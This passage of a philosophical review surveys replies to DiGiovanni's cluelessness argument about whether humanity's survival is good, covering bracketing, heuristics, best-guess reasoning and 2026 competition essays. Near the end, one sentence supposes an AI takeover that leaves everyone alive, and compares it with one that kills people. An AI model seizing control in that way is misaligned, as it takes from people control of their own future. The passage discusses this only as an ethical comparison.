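Buhler's three conditions, described earlier, give reasons to doubt that they would be. Besides failing to recognise a bad future, they might abandon a good one by mistake. If they did so a quarter of the time, the moderate pessimist would need s to be above 1/2.

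Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that nobody wise is in charge in the worst futures, so s is lowest where it matters most. Suppose wise governments would stop a harmful settlement of space 90% of the time, and careless or cruel ones 10% of the time. If five out of six bad futures have careless or cruel governments, s is only about 23%, and the moderate pessimist should still think survival is slightly bad.

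A decision to stay at home also has to bind everyone, because a single group that leaves could fill galaxies with its descendants. The option to stay lasts only until someone launches the first ships. Option value is therefore a better argument for delaying irreversible steps, such as settling space or setting up a permanent world government, than for survival alone.

### Building capacity

We could also try to put our successors in a better position to act. DiGiovanni discusses high-profile and low-profile ways of doing this.

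High-profile work includes building a movement, spreading values, gaining influence over advanced AI and making civilisation wiser. The usual argument for it is that powerful people tend to get what they want, so the future should go better by your standards if more of them share your values.

DiGiovanni objects that "power" covers many things, including access to advanced AI, influence over governments, bargaining strength and protection from catastrophe, and that gaining one may mean losing another. A campaign about dangerous AI might win over several ministers but also convince their rivals that AI is worth racing for. We have little evidence about such effects over the very long run, though the campaign's supporters will naturally assume that it increases their side's influence overall.

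Elias Schmied, commenting on DiGiovanni's summary of the argument, doubted that the risks of promoting wisdom, cooperation and altruism could outweigh the apparent benefits. One of those risks is a commitment race, in which rivals each rush to commit to threats before the other does.

Low-profile work includes saving money, doing research that you share selectively, and getting to know influential people with very similar priorities. It seems safer because it changes little else in the meantime. But DiGiovanni points out that other people might copy your saving and fail to fund something urgent. Thinking about one kind of project might also make it more salient to you and lead you to attempt something worse than you otherwise would have.

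He admits that these side effects sound like nitpicking, but replies that the benefits are just as speculative. Suppose your savings have a 1% chance of paying for a project worth 100 units, and a chance somewhere between 0% and 2% of displacing an equally good one. The expected net effect is then anywhere from −1 to +1 units.

Michael St Jules suggests hedging by giving our successors the means to repair whatever harm we do now. DiGiovanni replies that this fails if the harm is irreversible by the time our successors understand it, or if the people who gain power don't share our values.

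Research could make the sign determinate. In the earlier example, survival had no determinate sign because a could be anything from −0.2 to 1, but everyone on the committee would favour survival if researchers could show that a is at most 0.5. Aldred and Tremlett report that Vinding's graded rule also favours research and flexible resources. Even DiGiovanni says that anyone who can justify such cautious work without arbitrary judgements should do it instead of more popular projects, though he hasn't seen a convincing justification.

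### Following simple rules

A complicated model can fit past data perfectly and still predict badly, because it fits chance variation as well as real patterns. Simple rules sometimes predict better. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen explore this idea in a 2020 paper on heuristics for clueless agents. DiGiovanni takes the paper as a proposal to compare actions by such rules instead of estimating their total value.

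He answers that even if a rule favours an action, that doesn't explain why the action would have better consequences. We would need some reason to think the rule favours actions with better consequences, and people have tested rules only on decisions whose results they could see.

Christiano gives a reason that doesn't depend on past success. An argument with more steps has more places to go wrong, so we should be more confident in an action's simple effects than in its complicated ones. If the complicated effects are unlikely or cancel out, actions with good simple effects should do better overall.

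However, there may be far more complicated effects than simple ones. Suppose each step in an argument has a 50% chance of being right, and each effect leads to three more. Our credence should then be 50% in an effect one step away and 12.5% in an effect three steps away. But there are nine effects at three steps for every one at the first, so their credences add up to more than twice as much. If all the effects are equally large and the more distant ones mostly point the same way, together they can outweigh the simple effect. DiGiovanni thinks we have no good reason to assume that they average out.

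It is also unclear which rule to follow. "Don't let everyone die" and "don't risk astronomical suffering" are both simple rules, but someone who thinks the human future might contain such suffering can't follow both. Rules about methods, such as being honest and avoiding steps you can't undo, conflict less often, but they leave open whether to work on preventing extinction at all.

Another approach, cluster thinking, is to evaluate actions using several different models of the world and give more weight to the models that seem least likely to leave out something important. This limits the damage that one bad model can do. DiGiovanni objects that even our best model needs some way to compare actions, and that all of our models may leave out the same important factors.

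### Continuing to act on a best guess

We could also think as carefully as we can and then do whatever seems best. Nobody has proved that rational people must have imprecise credences, and anyone with precise ones can always compare two actions.

Some philosophers, including Richard Chappell, hold that certain actions are so obviously better for the world than others that we should reject any argument to the contrary, even before we find the mistake in it. DiGiovanni replies that we can't simply see that an action has better total consequences, because we would have to weigh an enormous number of effects.

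One entrant in the August 2026 competition on cluelessness compares us to a weak chess player who can barely see two moves ahead. The entrant says this player has no idea what a grandmaster would choose but still has good reasons for a move, such as defending the king. The player does have good reasons, but chess players learned that defending the king is usually wise from games whose results they knew. A novice who follows their advice therefore has reason to expect that a grandmaster would often approve.

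Michael Dickens, in a shortlisted essay, appeals to the record of good political forecasters, as Lewis does. DiGiovanni agrees that political forecasts differ from judgements about the far future only in degree, but thinks the difference is large enough to matter. He says a comparison is arbitrary when we have no more justification for one verdict than for another, not merely when we lack a formal proof.

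dan.pandori (2026), in *The Learning Trap*, tries to settle the matter with simulations of agents who act on best guesses and agents who don't. In one of the models, exploring unfamiliar options for long enough and then using what you have learned beats staying with what you know. DiGiovanni grants that this works if there is enough time, but replies that we don't know how much time we have, and that exploration might do lasting harm before it pays off.

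People who trust their best guess can't simply return to the standard case for survival, though. DiGiovanni points out that they should account for as many strange considerations as possible, including aliens and acausal effects. In the earlier example, a best guess that aliens would do as well as us made preventing extinction only about a sixth as valuable as in an empty universe, and a guess that they would do slightly better than us made it harmful.

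DiGiovanni also asks people to be honest about which position they hold. You might work on AI risk because you have weighed the consequences and think it does good, or you might have no idea whether it does good and continue because nobody has suggested anything better. Your behaviour could be the same in both cases, but you should be readier to change course in the second.

### Setting aside the effects we can't judge

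*Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025) proposes ignoring the effects we are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. Clifton developed this rule, called bracketing, in a working paper with Kollin, DiGiovanni and Macé. For example, suppose you can give money to a vaccine programme or a museum, and your committee compares them as follows.

| Who is affected | Value of choosing the vaccines over the museum |
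|---|---|
| People alive now | +10 |
| Everyone in the far future | −1,000 to +2,000 |
| Everyone | −990 to +2,010 |

The total has no determinate sign, so the unanimity rule allows either choice. Under bracketing, you set aside the far future and choose the vaccines because they are better for people alive now. You only have to claim that the effects on the far future give you no usable reason to prefer either option, not that they cancel out.

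Bracketing tends to favour projects with near-term benefits, since those are the effects we can judge. It can also support preventing a pandemic, but for the sake of the people the pandemic would kill. Suppose a $1 billion programme reduces the chance that a pandemic kills all eight billion of us by 1 in 100,000. It saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. That is several times GiveWell's estimate of the cost of doing as much good with bed nets. If the programme instead reduces the chance by 1 in 10,000, each life costs $1,250, which is competitive. So someone who adopts bracketing has to compare existential-risk work with other charity by its near-term cost-effectiveness.

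One reader of *Bracketing cluelessness* felt that the proposal solves the problem by ignoring it. A more specific objection is that its verdict depends on how we group the effects. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* (Aitchison, 2026) considers a £1,000 donation to an effective anti-malaria charity. The benefit to the children it saves is a strong, well-supported reason to give. The children may grow up to eat many animals, but we don't know how much those animals would suffer or how to weigh that against a child's life.

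If we put the children in one group and all animals in another, the effects on the animals are unclear, so we set them aside and donate. A commenter suggested a different grouping, with the animals those children will eat in one group and everyone else, including the children, in the other. Donating is clearly bad for the first group and its effect on the second is unclear, so we set aside the group with the children and keep the money.

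Aitchison thinks the grouping isn't arbitrary, because we have good evidence that bed nets prevent disease but none for most of the later chains of events we can imagine. But people who eat meat do cause more farming, so evidence alone doesn't rule out the commenter's grouping. Aitchison admits the reasons may leave us clueless about the final answer.

In *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, Kokko (2026) places a horizon at the point where we can no longer make meaningful guesses about effects. We may care just as much about effects beyond it, but they can't guide our choice any more than events we can't affect can. DiGiovanni replies, as he did to Rahman, that we do have information about the distant effects, but it points in different directions. If so, there may be no clear horizon, and our information may just get gradually more ambiguous.

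### The 2026 competition and what impartiality requires

Several of these replies come from the Cluelessness Critiques Competition. The Effective Altruism Forum's *CFP*, a call for papers with a deadline of 14 August 2026, invited critiques of DiGiovanni's three-premise argument. Macroscopic Ventures funded the prizes. Aldred and Tremlett report that Thornley won the first prize of $2,500, and that Vinding and a writer called Impartial Partially shared second place, winning $1,500 each. The judges withheld a further prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional essay, and that prize remains open to anyone who can solve or refute the problem.

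Some of the best entries on impartiality argue that we can treat everyone equally without adding up everything that happens to them. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) proposes comparing the options for each person separately, setting aside anyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adding up the rest. Because the effects are grouped by person, we can't regroup them to get the answer we want.

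The essay tests this on an example from Kollin and co-authors. The flip of a coin with unknown bias determines how well three people, here called Ada, Ben and Carla, do under options A and B.

| | Ada | Ben | Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heads | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, tails | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, heads | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, tails | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Ada does better under A however the coin lands. Ben has better prospects under A only if the chance of heads is above 2/3, and Carla only if it is below 1/3, so the comparison is unclear for both. If we set them aside, we choose A. But B has the higher total whether the coin lands heads or tails, so Kollin and co-authors prefer a rule that looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined comparison is clear. Here that group is all three people, so we choose B.

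*Impartial Partially* defends A because Ada could object if we chose B, while neither Ben nor Carla, given what we know, could object if we chose A. Mogensen, one of the judges, replies that we could use the name Twiggy for whoever would get 20 under B. Twiggy would certainly do worse under A, so Twiggy could object too. This reply is a serious problem for the defense because we seem to care about whoever will lose 20, even if we don't yet know who it is.

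The rule is also hard to apply to survival, because most of the people affected will exist only if humanity survives. Clifton worries that if we count them, their conflicting interests make the total unclear again. Impartial Partially considers an action that saves Mel from malaria, a benefit of 5, but might also create Alice, who would suffer at a level of −10. If we can't say how likely Alice is to exist, the total is anywhere from −5 to +5. The author accepts this and thinks we shouldn't have a preference in such a case. DiGiovanni thought the essay strengthened the case for comparing people separately, but he suspects that in practice every option helps some future people and harms others.

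They also disagree about how much a bracketed verdict should count. Impartial Partially points out that if an action saves a life and has a 50% chance of enormous later benefit and a 50% chance of enormous later harm, we treat saving the life as decisive. It isn't obvious why saving the life should be a weaker reason when the balance of later effects is unclear rather than even. DiGiovanni feels that it is weaker, though he finds this hard to explain. But he would also consider sparing someone he loves from pointless pain a weighty reason to act, even if he were clueless about the effects on the rest of their life.

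In an essay also on the shortlist, IsaacD argues that we owe it to everyone who will exist, whenever they live, not to seriously harm them, but that nobody has a claim to be created. Suppose one energy policy prevents catastrophic warming, while another allows it and spends the savings on creating a vast number of happy digital minds. IsaacD prefers the first policy even if the second produces more total wellbeing, because the happiness of extra minds can't outweigh people's claims against serious harm.

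On this view, the loss of future generations wrongs nobody. If everyone freely chose to have no children and humanity ended peacefully, something valuable might be lost, but nobody would have a complaint. Any realistic extinction, however, would kill and injure people who do have claims, so we have a strong duty to prevent it.

However, the view counts the suffering of future people but not the value of creating happy ones, so the distant effects of survival could count only against survival. IsaacD responds by limiting the duty to harms that come about in ways we understand. This limit is reasonable, but it brings back a boundary that depends on our evidence. DiGiovanni earlier objected that existing bracketing approaches either leave some beings out for no good reason or don't help us decide. IsaacD's distinction has a reason behind it, since philosophers used it long before they discussed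 cluelessness, but it still leaves many decisions open.

Nicholaos Jones, in an essay listed in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), questions whether impartiality requires us to consider every possible consequence. A judge can be impartial by being competent, diligent and unbiased about the matters before the court. A commenter replied that they care about the overall effects of their actions, so they would need a moral argument for ignoring some of them. Jones answered that people who can't have what they want may still be able to get a form of impartial altruism they can use. This may satisfy someone who wants to be fair, but it leaves open whether humanity's survival is good.

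Marc Moffett argues that whether an action is altruistic depends on its aim. On his view, if you have considered all the evidence you can get and still can't tell which of two actions is better, you can toss a coin and still be acting for the good of others. The judges found his essay particularly well argued but less relevant to action.

Moffett also suggests that some actions, such as education, tend to preserve their good effects, because learning helps people learn more and correct mistakes. A commenter objected that education could also help people build dangerous AI or farm small animals on other planets. Moffett replied that even selfish people try to avoid the worst outcomes, and that lessons about humility and bias might do good for longer than other teaching. This gives some hope, but selfish people mostly avoid outcomes that are bad for themselves and may not care about the animals.

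DiGiovanni's general reply to the entrants is that they must show that the reasons for an action outweigh the reasons against it once we include its distant effects. He says he never denied that we have impartial reasons to help people.

### Protecting people alive now

None of this affects reasons that don't depend on total consequences. Besides honesty, DiGiovanni mentions compassion, and elsewhere integrity and care for the people we love. He also argues that the line between impartial reasons and these others isn't arbitrary the way a line between effects can be, because we had the other reasons anyway.

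Many moral considerations favour preventing a catastrophe, if only because nearly everyone alive wants to stay alive. Governments have a duty to protect their citizens, and parents their children. A scientist who works with dangerous viruses has a duty not to release them, regardless of what aliens would do with the galaxy if humanity went extinct.

Self-interest is also a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If you expect to live another forty years, reducing the chance that a catastrophe kills you this year by 0.1 percentage points adds about two weeks to your life expectancy. If 50 million adults would each pay $100 for that, their government could justify spending $5 billion on it without considering future generations.

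People may also care about humanity in particular, as they care about their family or country. They may want languages, music and scientific projects to continue, and they may want grandchildren. This concern is partial, and it gives no reason to think a human civilisation is better than an alien one. But parents don't need to show that their child is better than other children before saving the child's life.

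These reasons favour somewhat different priorities from the standard case. If we count only duties to people alive now, the second of Parfit's two wars, which kills everyone, is only about 1% worse than the first, so preventing large disasters that leave survivors matters almost as much as preventing extinction. Special concern for humanity's future makes extinction worse relative to those disasters, though nobody can say by how much. An AI takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable would violate fewer of these duties than one that killed people, although many people would still object to losing control of their future.

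We also need a way to combine these reasons with an impartial view that gives no answer. If we take a weighted average of how well an action does under each moral view, a single view under which the options can't be ranked can make the average indeterminate. In *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, Di Giovanni (2025) therefore proposes setting aside moral views that give no answer, much as Clifton sets aside effects. On this approach, if the impartial view gives no answer on whether to prevent a pandemic and the duty to protect living people favors preventing it, we should prevent it.

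The grouping problem also arises here, because the verdict can depend on whether we treat, say, suffering-focused and classical utilitarianism as one view or two. If we group them, there might be no verdict, while a suffering-focused view alone might imply a clear verdict against survival. But someone who thinks impartial reasons really are indeterminate has no impartial objection to protecting the people around them. If D were clearly negative, they would face a painful conflict between the good of the universe and the lives of everyone they know.
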